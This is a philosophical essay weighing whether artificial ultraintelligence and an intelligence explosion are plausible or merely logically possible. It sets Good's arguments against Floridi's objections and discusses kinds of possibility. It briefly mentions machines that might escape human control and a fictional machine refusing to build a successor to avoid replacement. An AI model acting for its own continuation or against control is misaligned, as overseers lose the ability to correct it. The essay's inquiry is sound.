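# Is artificial ultraintelligence a plausible prospect or only a logical possibility?

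## What an ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion are

An ultraintelligent machine is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, so that progress keeps accelerating. Both terms go back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time. Most writers now say "superintelligence" for roughly what Good meant by ultraintelligence.

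### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition covers all intellectual activities, it excludes a chess program, and also a machine that outdoes every living mathematician but drafts poor contracts.

Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Later philosophers have rebuilt the argument premise by premise, because the ability to design better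 machines does not by itself guarantee an explosion.

Good added that people would never have to invent anything again after this machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the line often drop this condition; History of Information ends its quotation just before it. The condition applies only to the remark about the last invention. Good's reasoning doesn't make the intelligence explosion depend on docility, since a disobedient machine could design successors as well as an obedient one.

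Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By an "explosive" development Good meant one far faster than any science had seen. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to make do with machines that search, translate and write uninspired poetry at great speed. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, so in 1962, at least, he was making a prediction about the world that he knew could be wrong.

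He attached dates too. The 1962 essay has a guess of 1978. The 1965 paper has the more careful forecast that people would "more probable than not" build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, and the miss bears on how far to trust forecasts in this field. Some of his engineering guesses look better today. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which its makers would teach partly by positive and negative reinforcement. (He also suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.)

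### Four things that come apart

Discussions of Good's idea tend to slide between human-level AI, ultraintelligence, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a working definition of "artificial general intelligence" as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. In its illustration, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is stricter than Good's, because his machine only has to surpass each individual person.

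Recursive self-improvement is any feedback loop in which AI contributes to making its successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term in this wide sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. The AI industry often uses the term more narrowly, for AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in Ord's sense, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not yet reached the narrower kind.

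For its interviews with 25 researchers, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI develops a more advanced one "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself without human intervention.

An imaginary laboratory shows how each of the four can occur without the next. If its AI system can do whatever an ordinary employee can do, but costs more to run than the employee's salary, the laboratory has human-level AI, but this need not lead to much else. B. V. Bowden made a similar point on British television in 1962, when he said there is no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion, and that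 if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two.

A system could be ultraintelligent, outthinking everyone alive, without recursive self-improvement if its owners had it design drugs and kept it away from AI research. Good knew a similar case from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of a job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer does not address the case where the owners forbid the improvement.

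A more modest system could improve itself recursively without causing an intelligence explosion. For example, it might help design a successor that is 10% more efficient. The successor then finds a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. However many rounds follow, the total gain levels off at about 21%. If the gains grow instead, from 10% to 20% to 40%, and no round takes longer than the one before, progress accelerates and there is an intelligence explosion for as long as the pattern holds. But the pattern may break while the systems are still worse than the best humans at many things, in which case the explosion stops short of ultraintelligence.

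It is also an open question whether an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying progress at a threshold in the whole research system of people, machines and AI, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. On that view, an explosion could begin with systems well below human level in many respects, if they are good enough at AI research.

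### How AI models are made and improved

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections, called "weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make these systems. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, they run this material through the network, and the algorithm changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular purpose.

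Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers then add software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model use tools, store details and carry out plans. A model with scaffolding is called an AI agent. Running a finished model, known as inference, takes computing power, and takes more when the model reasons at length before answering. In 2025, improvements came increasingly from post-training and extra computation during inference, and less from making models larger.

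Most of the research happens before the final training run of a released model. Researchers try an idea on a small model, keep it if it helps, and check whether it still helps at a larger scale. This takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train and run models and to do experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and models that the companies never released. Researchers with better ideas, human or artificial, would still need chips to test them on. Companies are buying those chips on a large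 scale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

Three trends drive progress, and Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate the size of each. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, so a result that takes 900 chips this year would take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Economists of AI call this efficiency progress. The product of the three estimates is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates of efficiency progress are as high as sixfold a year.

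Efficiency is the only one of the three that a laboratory can improve through research alone, using the chips it already has. Much of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human staff held fixed.

AI can enter this process almost anywhere. Ord lists several openings:

- new tools and processes for making faster chips, or better designs for the chips that existing factories can already make
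- a pre-training process that is cheaper and quicker, or one that yields a more capable model
- fine-tuning, where a system could find ways to adjust its own weights
- the scaffolding around the model

Some of these have precedents. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation these networks perform constantly. Writing code is now the most visible case. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Axios noted two months later that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

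Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected much the same path, in which AI tools first make researchers faster, then take over whole sub-tasks under human direction, and eventually run complete research cycles by themselves. However much of the work AI does, each pass through the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He thinks it could be months or years for many of the loops. It is presumably much shorter for a change to scaffolding than for one that needs a new chip factory.

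### What is in dispute

Nobody in the dispute says that ultraintelligence is logically impossible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose objection gave the question its present form, grants that such a machine is logically possible but holds that nothing more can be said for it. His opponents think that arguments about the feedback loop, measurements of AI research or the record of progress support the prospect well enough for people to plan around it. The strength of their case depends largely on which of the following claims they mean, because evidence for one may lend little support to another.

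1. **AI speeds up AI research.** One can check this by measuring how much faster people and laboratories work with AI than without it.
2. **The speed-up sustains itself.** Each round of improvement has to bring about enough further improvement to keep progress accelerating, even as the remaining problems get harder. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has published the text of a statement by staff of the major Western AI companies which accepts that full automation of AI research could be close, and adds that it is hard to predict "exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".
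3. **It ends in ultraintelligence in Good's sense.** The process must not hit a ceiling first, and skill at improving AI must carry over to every other intellectual activity.
4. **The result would be catastrophic.** Good did not think this followed. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, though he conceded that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant.

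A reader can accept a later claim and reject an earlier one. Human researchers might build ultraintelligent machines over many decades without any self-sustaining acceleration. Fast enough improvement might also end in disaster while the machines were still far from meeting Good's definition.

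## Floridi's argument that ultraintelligence is only logically possible

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who founded the philosophy of information and now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, he wrote that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". By true AI he means machines with minds, such as HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, rather than devices like robot vacuum cleaners. "H.A.L." in the title stands for "humanity at large", which he considers the real problem.

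A year later, Floridi (2016) made the argument in the *Financial Times*, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. His longer 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compares the future of AI to a dark room, where a visitor can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi (2022) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. There he quotes Good's definition and mostly writes "ultraintelligence" instead of his earlier term, "superintelligence".

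### Neither Singularitarian nor AItheist

Floridi divides the people who argue about true AI into two churches and joins neither. Singularitarians believe in a technological singularity, by which he means the arrival of ultraintelligence. They think it may come to dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a duty to prevent it or make it benign. In 2015 he described them as thinking superintelligence likely, and in 2022 he widened this to "likely or at least not impossible". Floridi also thinks it is not impossible, so he agrees with anyone who claims only that.

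AItheists hold that true AI can never exist. In their view, computers are only Turing machines, Alan Turing's abstract model of computation, which manipulate symbols by rule without thinking or knowing anything. Floridi counts the American philosopher John Searle among them. In a 2014 review of Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution*, Searle accused him of believing in true AI. Floridi called this nonsense and said he agreed with much of Searle's scepticism. But he rejects the inference that, because computers don't think, philosophers can ignore them. He also complains that AItheists keep changing their list of things computers cannot do.

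Floridi expects machines to perform more and more tasks, some of them beyond human abilities, and he ranks the resulting change in people's view of themselves with those that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud brought about. He objects to singularitarianism, which he sees as a distraction. He writes that it is a rich-world preoccupation when some 2.2 billion people have no safely managed drinking water. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, reads him as defending attention to slow, undramatic harms against stories of sudden and spectacular ones. This argument about priorities could be right even if ultraintelligence were quite likely, so his claim that ultraintelligence is only logically possible needs other support.

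### The bare "could"

Floridi argues that some form of artificial ultraintelligence could develop, but only in the sense that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea. A happily married bachelor is impossible because the idea contradicts itself. It is logically possible that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, or that aliens live among us, too well hidden for anyone to have noticed, but sensible people don't plan around either possibility.

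He illustrates the point with pairs of examples. Someone who already feels unwell has a reason to say "I could be sick tomorrow", but no one has a reason to say "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being", even though nobody can refute it. Similarly, if you live in Japan, an earthquake could happen, and you could also be the first immortal human. Neither statement is contradictory, but only the earthquake is worth preparing for. Floridi thinks ultraintelligence, like the butterfly and the immortal human, is only logically possible.

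Floridi takes a further analogy from Bertrand Russell's 1952 essay on the existence of God. Suppose Russell claims that a china teapot, too small for the most powerful telescopes to reveal, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody can disprove this, but he would be talking nonsense if he said that people therefore have no business doubting it. The person who claims the teapot exists has to produce the evidence. Floridi calls belief in the singularity a case of "teapotism" and challenges somebody to show what, in current or foreseeable computer science, makes ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible". Until then, he thinks, people may ignore it.

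Floridi is right on the central point of logic. A story in which AI research stalls permanently next year is as consistent as Good's story of an intelligence explosion, so consistency is no reason to prefer either.

The analogies are also meant to place ultraintelligence among the things a sensible person disregards, and justifying that takes facts as well as logic. People doubt the teapot because they know how teapots are made and have no reason to think that anyone put one into orbit between the Earth and Mars. They doubt that they will live forever because everyone born before 1900 has died. They prepare for earthquakes in Japan because the country has had many and geologists know the cause. In each example, the reader supplies the background knowledge that settles the matter. For AI, that knowledge has to come from what AI systems do and how engineers build them, and it changes from year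 to year, unlike the evidence about teapots.

Floridi also claims more than the teapot analogy supports. He compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, and concludes that "it is not going to happen". One can show that such a calculation would take too long by counting its steps and multiplying by the time each takes, but he offers no such count for ultraintelligence. He is impatient with experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time", because he thinks people should panic at once if something like the Terminator were merely some way off. His own answer is "not now, not never", to the best of our knowledge, and that qualification makes his verdict depend on what people knew in 2022.

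Simeone contrasts Floridi with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to revive Good's idea. On Simeone's reading, Bostrom thinks "logical possibility is enough" to justify thinking about the risks, while Floridi asks for plausibility. This seems unfair to Bostrom. Simeone herself reports that he points to the state of the field, which shows no sign of slowing down, and that he defends making probabilistic predictions under uncertainty. In arguing this way, Bostrom accepts Floridi's demand for evidence and believes he can meet it.

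### His answers to other arguments

Singularitarians sometimes retreat to a conditional claim that if ultraintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, and more firmly than the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote only that full artificial intelligence "could" end the human race. But Floridi adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. The reply succeeds because a true conditional is no evidence for its if-clause. However, Floridi also makes a large concession by accepting without argument that such a machine would be a disaster, which Good did not assume.

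At other times, he writes, Singularitarians start from real problems, such as job losses and drones that go astray, and jump to the fear that their next car will have a mind of its own. He asks how an ultraintelligent AI is supposed to evolve from the ability to park in a tight spot. Using an image he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he argues that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, because the journey ends at the top of the tree.

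The tree image fitted the technology fairly well when Floridi first used it. His examples in 2016 were two IBM machines, Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Neither could do the other's job. He added that his vacuum cleaner would get better at cleaning floors but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. In a 2026 interview, ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, he lists translation, diagnosis, checking legal documents, advanced mathematics, writing sonnets and drafting a holiday budget among the things AI now does. Much the same method of training produces all these abilities, often in a single model. Floridi may still be right that such progress does not lead to ultraintelligence, but it has gone much further than chess programs gave anyone reason to expect.

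The parking example also doesn't address the route to ultraintelligence that Good proposed, which depends on skill at designing machines. Floridi quotes Good's argument in full but never answers it. He comes closest when he discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and other board games better than any human by playing against itself. He compares it to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. This is a loop of self-improvement, but however long it runs, it produces only a better player, not a better designer of programs. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is about whether a similar loop can work for AI research.

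Floridi also responds to what he calls "the maths", usually Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He replies with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. Transistors cannot shrink forever, because at some size they melt. In the *Financial Times*, he added that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence.

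This counts against anyone who simply extends a line on a chart. But the early part of a sigmoid gives little idea where its ceiling is. On the logistic curve, the standard example and the one Floridi prints, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still nine tenths of its original value, and with noisy data nobody could tell the curve from an exponential. People know roughly how large a turkey can grow because they know something about the limits of its legs and heart. To use the sigmoid against ultraintelligence, one would have to show that the ceiling for AI lies below the level in Good's definition. A limit on the size of transistors doesn't show that, because cheaper hardware is only one of the three trends behind recent progress.

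The last argument came from a colleague in Floridi's department, who said that people once wrongly thought flying was impossible, so we should take the singularity very seriously. Floridi objected that the argument would be no worse if one replaced the singularity with anything else, including immortality. The argument is indeed worthless as an analogy, but the history of flight does suggest that a confident "impossible" from experts is weak evidence when they can't name the obstacle. Birds also showed that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Human brains are similar evidence for human-level intelligence, but nobody has an example of anything that outthinks every human at everything.

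Floridi also rejects the "better safe than sorry" argument, which he says would oblige everyone to carry a wooden stake in case of vampires.

### The aubergine bet

So far the argument has needed few facts about AI, but Floridi did offer some, and he was willing to bet on one of them. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said many people in AI believed a computer was within five years of passing. Floridi used that period as the deadline for his bet. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018. He invited Schmidt, Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to bet against him by promising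 to eat a food they disliked if no program won.

Floridi's bet that no program would win the gold medal by the deadline was a good one at the time, and none did. He reported in the *Financial Times* that a judge in the 2015 competition mentioned a car that would not go into a parking space "because it was too small", and asked which thing was too small. The program that took the consolation prize replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." In 2022, Floridi wrote that there was still no sign of a real winner, and that programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s. The competition had stopped after 2019, so no chatbot of the ChatGPT generation ever entered it.

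In 2022 Floridi went further than the bet and described a state of AI that would last "for any realistically foreseeable future". He used the Loebner Prize and the Turing test as illustrations, but his forecast about the Turing test failed in less than three years. In the same passage he described Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler.

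In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported two randomised experiments in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one with 126 students and the other with 158 people recruited online. In each round a judge held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had these instructions. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns users' remarks back into questions, 23% of the time.

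Turing predicted only that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In 2016 Floridi described a harder test, in which the judge must be unable to tell the difference 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met both standards, but without instructions to adopt a persona it fooled judges only 36% of the time. A judge with an hour and some practice might also do much better than one with only five minutes to chat.

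Floridi can consistently deny that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, because he always said that passing the test was necessary for a form of intelligence but not sufficient. He compared it to a driving test. If Alice fails, she is not a safe driver, but she may pass and still be unsafe. Imitating a shy young person for five minutes is also far from surpassing every human at everything. But Floridi also called the test a way to check "whether AI is getting any closer", and he used the long run of failures as evidence that it was not. GPT-4.5's success removes that evidence, and by the measure he chose, AI has got closer.

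### What he has said since

Floridi soon took account of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Writing in the Spanish-language magazine *Letras Libres*, Floridi (2023) granted that they process text with extraordinary success, often indistinguishably from a person, but denied that they reason or understand, or that they are a step towards any science-fiction AI. The title of his editorial from the same year, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, summarises his view. In a 2025 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, he developed the idea that agency can take several forms, some of which need no intelligence.

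Floridi gives the current version of his argument in an interview for ISSNAF, an organisation of Italian scientists and scholars in North America. He says that AI systems do work that until recently required a mind, but do it without understanding anything. His phone, for example, plays chess incomparably better than he does but understands only as much as his grandmother's coffee pot. He also says that people who promise a panacea and people who predict a catastrophe make the same mistake, since both take AI for an intelligence on its way to surpassing us. He first argued this in a newspaper column in February 2020 and says he has not changed his mind.

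In November he told Italpress, in *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), that AI is an extremely powerful tool which people should have a healthy fear of, and that the real worries are who controls what, data and the environment. The headline of a December interview, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), attributes to him the view that the theory of an AI apocalypse is the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. He had made a similar point about Schmidt, writing that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with financial reasons to say yes. This is a good reason to discount what executives say, but not to discount an experiment that anyone can repeat, and an AI company's critics can have motives too.

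### Whether agency without intelligence matters to Good's machine

Floridi's argument depends on what he means by intelligence. In 2022 he wrote that current and foreseeable technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros together always gives zero. If intelligence means understanding, consciousness or a mental life, he may well be right that these technologies have none. Language models' success at tasks would not refute him, because he expects machines to succeed without understanding.

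But Good defined his machine by what it does, and nothing in the definition requires it to enjoy intellectual work or know that it is doing any. A machine that wrote better proofs, contracts and chip designs than anyone alive would qualify even if it had no inner life. Today's systems already have some of this ability, as Floridi readily acknowledges. He writes that machines do more and more things better than people "without thinking", and that if someone wants to call this thinking, the disagreement is merely linguistic. Good's argument therefore still holds in Floridi's terms. Designing machines is a task, and if agency without intelligence can perform it better than engineers do, it can produce better agency without intelligence, which can repeat the process. Such a system's lack of understanding would be little help to people who lost their jobs or a war to it.

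Floridi's other factual premise has the same problem. In both 2015 and 2022 he wrote that we have no idea how we might begin to engineer true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. This may be true of building a mind, but developers have built models that can do mathematics and translate without working out how people do these things. They set up a network and a training procedure, and the models acquired the abilities through training. So people do know how to begin, though nobody knows whether this procedure leads to ultraintelligence.

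Floridi also points out that every computer is a version of a Turing machine, and that nobody can explain how a conscious, empathic entity might emerge from one. This argument resembles those of the AItheists he criticises. The mathematical limits on Turing machines would matter for performance only if people could do intellectual work beyond those limits, and he doesn't claim that they can. Elsewhere he approvingly quotes Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the question is meaningless, it is hard to see how the answer could be "logically possible but utterly implausible". Turing proposed asking instead what the machine can do, and Good's definition takes the same approach.

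Floridi's idea supports a better argument against Good, though he doesn't make it himself. If some intellectual work requires understanding, a system without it will hit a limit in what it can do. His observation that machines succeed where people have rearranged the world to suit them suggests one place to look for that limit. Carmakers, for example, build factories around their robots. In the ISSNAF interview he says that we are digitising the world to fit AI, when we might have made AI intelligent enough to fit the world. If that is why AI works, it should be less successful in surroundings that haven't been adapted to it, and a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would be a long way off. But AI research suits machines unusually well, because it works with code and data and runs most of its experiments on computers. So the limit would restrict AI least in AI research,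 the one activity that an intelligence explosion needs, and would appear later, when skill at AI research had to carry over to everything else.

The other place is judgement, since Floridi says in the same interview that people must judge whether a piece of work should exist, for what purpose, and what should be given up for it. He means this as a lesson about responsibility and human self-understanding, but one can also read it as a claim about ability. Researchers have to choose which problems to work on, which experiments deserve scarce chips and which surprising results to believe. If those choices take understanding, AI systems should stay poor at them however good they become at writing the code and running the experiments, and people would still limit the pace of every round of improvement. People can check this, unlike the teapot, in the laboratories where AI already does part of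 the research.

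## Kinds of possibility, and what makes a possibility live

Floridi's charge depends on the word "could", which has several meanings. An engineer who says that a bridge could collapse may mean that the laws of physics allow it, or only that she can't rule it out because she hasn't seen the inspection report. Philosophers give these meanings separate names because a claim can be possible in one sense and impossible in another.

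### Four meanings of "could"

A claim is logically possible as long as it contains no contradiction, and checking for one requires no evidence about the world. Floridi grants ultraintelligence this kind of possibility.

A claim is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that physical possibility in this standard sense is just a special case of logical possibility. It is still a test of consistency, with the laws of nature added as premises, so passing it is no reason to expect something to happen. For example, people don't expect all the air in a bedroom to rush into one corner, even though the laws of mechanics allow it.

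Something is technically feasible if people could build it from known methods and resources, or from foreseeable extensions of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* treats technological limits as a separate reason why a thing cannot be done. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) points out that a possible outcome may not be achievable. The number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, for example, but nobody can make it so. He thinks the environmental group WWF came close to forgetting this in 2011, when it published a scenario for an almost fully renewable world energy supply by 2050 and concluded that the goal was achievable. The scenario relies on many favourable assumptions that governments may have no way of making true.

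Whatever is technically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. Epistemic possibility doesn't fit into this series because it depends on what people know. *Epistemic Modality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that it might rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather. On the most common definition, a claim is epistemically possible for a group if nobody in it knows that the claim is false. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, collects several variants of this definition. G. E. Moore required only that people not be certain the claim is false. Ian Hacking added that no practicable investigation would show it to be false, so people can't say that it might be raining if they could look out of the window and see that it isn't.

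| Case | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Technically feasible? | Epistemically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A round square | No | No | No | No |
| Travel faster than light | Yes | No, if relativity is right | No | Only as far as relativity is in doubt |
| A china teapot orbiting between Earth and Mars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| An asteroid strike on a city this century | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
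| An aeroplane, as judged in 1900 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though experts disagreed | Yes |

The teapot is possible in more of the table's senses than its reputation suggests. In 2018 SpaceX put a car into an orbit around the sun that reaches past Mars, and the same could be done with a teapot. Whether the teapot is epistemically possible depends on how strictly one uses the word "know". Most people would say they know there is no such teapot, although nobody has searched.

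An asteroid strike does not depend on anyone building anything, and asteroids have hit the Earth before, so the only open questions are when and where. Powered flight, as of 1900, is harder to classify. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides by his death in 1896, and petrol engines were getting lighter, so an aeroplane was a foreseeable extension of known methods. The Wright brothers flew one in December 1903. Many competent people in 1900 did not foresee it, but their doubts had no effect on whether it was technically feasible.

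### Possible because nobody knows

Some claims are epistemically possible only because people are ignorant. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, a counterexample was epistemically possible, and mathematicians had searched for one, though it was logically impossible all along. Similarly, faster-than-light travel is epistemically possible for someone who has never heard of relativity.

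Possibility theory, a mathematical alternative to probability, makes this exact. *What's the worst case?* (2019), an essay on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, describes its two measures. The possibility of an event U, written π(U), is 0 if people can reject U as impossible. The necessity N(U) is 1 if their knowledge makes U certain. The two are related by N(U) = 1 − π(not U). Someone who knows nothing about U sets both π(U) and π(not U) to 1, so N(U) and N(not U) are both 0. Probabilities for U and its opposite must add up to 1, but possibilities don't have to, so π(U) can be 1 even when there is no evidence about U.

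The philosopher John Norton thinks this makes epistemic possibility nearly worthless. He objects that such accounts derive possibility from ignorance and "allow the assertion of possibilities where prudence would dictate silence" (quoted in Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, *Modeling the Possible*, 2025). In *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, he proposes that the possible is what our evidence "positively allows". Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew keep the term, but count a claim as epistemically possible only if it has a non-negligible probability on all the available evidence.

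Someone who says that an ultraintelligent machine could arrive may mean only that nobody has ruled it out, or may mean that there is some reason to think it will. Listeners often can't tell which claim they have agreed to.

### What imagination is worth

Many people believe in an ultraintelligent machine, or fear one, because they can easily picture it, but people can also picture machines that are impossible. In 1618 the English physician Robert Fludd described a watermill that would pump its own water back uphill and so run forever. It is easy to imagine the wheel turning and the water going round while overlooking friction, which takes energy at every turn and makes the machine impossible.

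In 1998 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that imagination fails in this way once people leave familiar ground. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) summarises his position as a moderate scepticism. On this view, people know plenty about what is possible in daily life and in science, for instance that the table could have stood by the other wall, but they have no knowledge, or even reasonable belief, that remote things such as disembodied souls are possible. Van Inwagen compares this with judging distances by eye, which works for a tree across a field but not for the sun.

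Van Inwagen's best-known example is transparent iron. He argues that to imagine it, one would have to imagine how iron atoms could be arranged to let light through, in the detail a solid-state physicist works with. Hardly anyone who claims to be able to imagine transparent iron has done this. One can imagine a scientist accepting the Nobel Prize for discovering it and holding up something that looks like glass, but in his view this is only a scene in which people call a clear lump "iron".

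Stephen Yablo had defended imagination as a guide to possibility five years earlier, in a paper that *Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?"* (2021) calls a watershed for the subject. Yablo holds that to conceive of p is to imagine a world that one takes to make p true, and that doing so is evidence that p is possible. *Moderate Modal Skepticism* contrasts this view with van Inwagen's, which is that conceiving is no evidence at all in the remote cases.

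The best reply to van Inwagen treats imagination like eyesight. Eyesight is sometimes wrong, but seeing a cup is still a reason to believe it is there until something counts against it. Yablo also explains that people find impossible things conceivable because they don't know some fact that rules them out, or don't realize that it does. Fludd's watermill is a good example, with friction as the missing fact. If a serious search turns up no such fact, being able to imagine something is still some evidence that it is possible.

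This reply is weaker than it seems, because failing to find the missing fact means little when people have hardly begun to search for it. Yablo also allows that people may be unable to decide whether they can conceive of something, and transparent iron looks like such a case. Zia Ali Nasab Pour, in *Van Inwagen's Modal Skepticism and The Scope of Modal knowledge*, argues that one can accept both Yablo's account of how such beliefs are justified and van Inwagen's verdict on iron. On either view, picturing a finished thing gives little evidence that it is possible, and a worked-out account of how its parts would produce it gives much more. The philosophers are also arguing about what is possible in the widest sense, with the laws of nature free to vary. A claim about what can happen in this world has to meet a stricter standard, so imagination is an even poorer guide to it.

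H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. His bombs keep exploding for weeks, because radioactive decay was all he had to work from. He roughly imagined the outcome but had no idea of the mechanism.

### How climate scientists sort their possibilities

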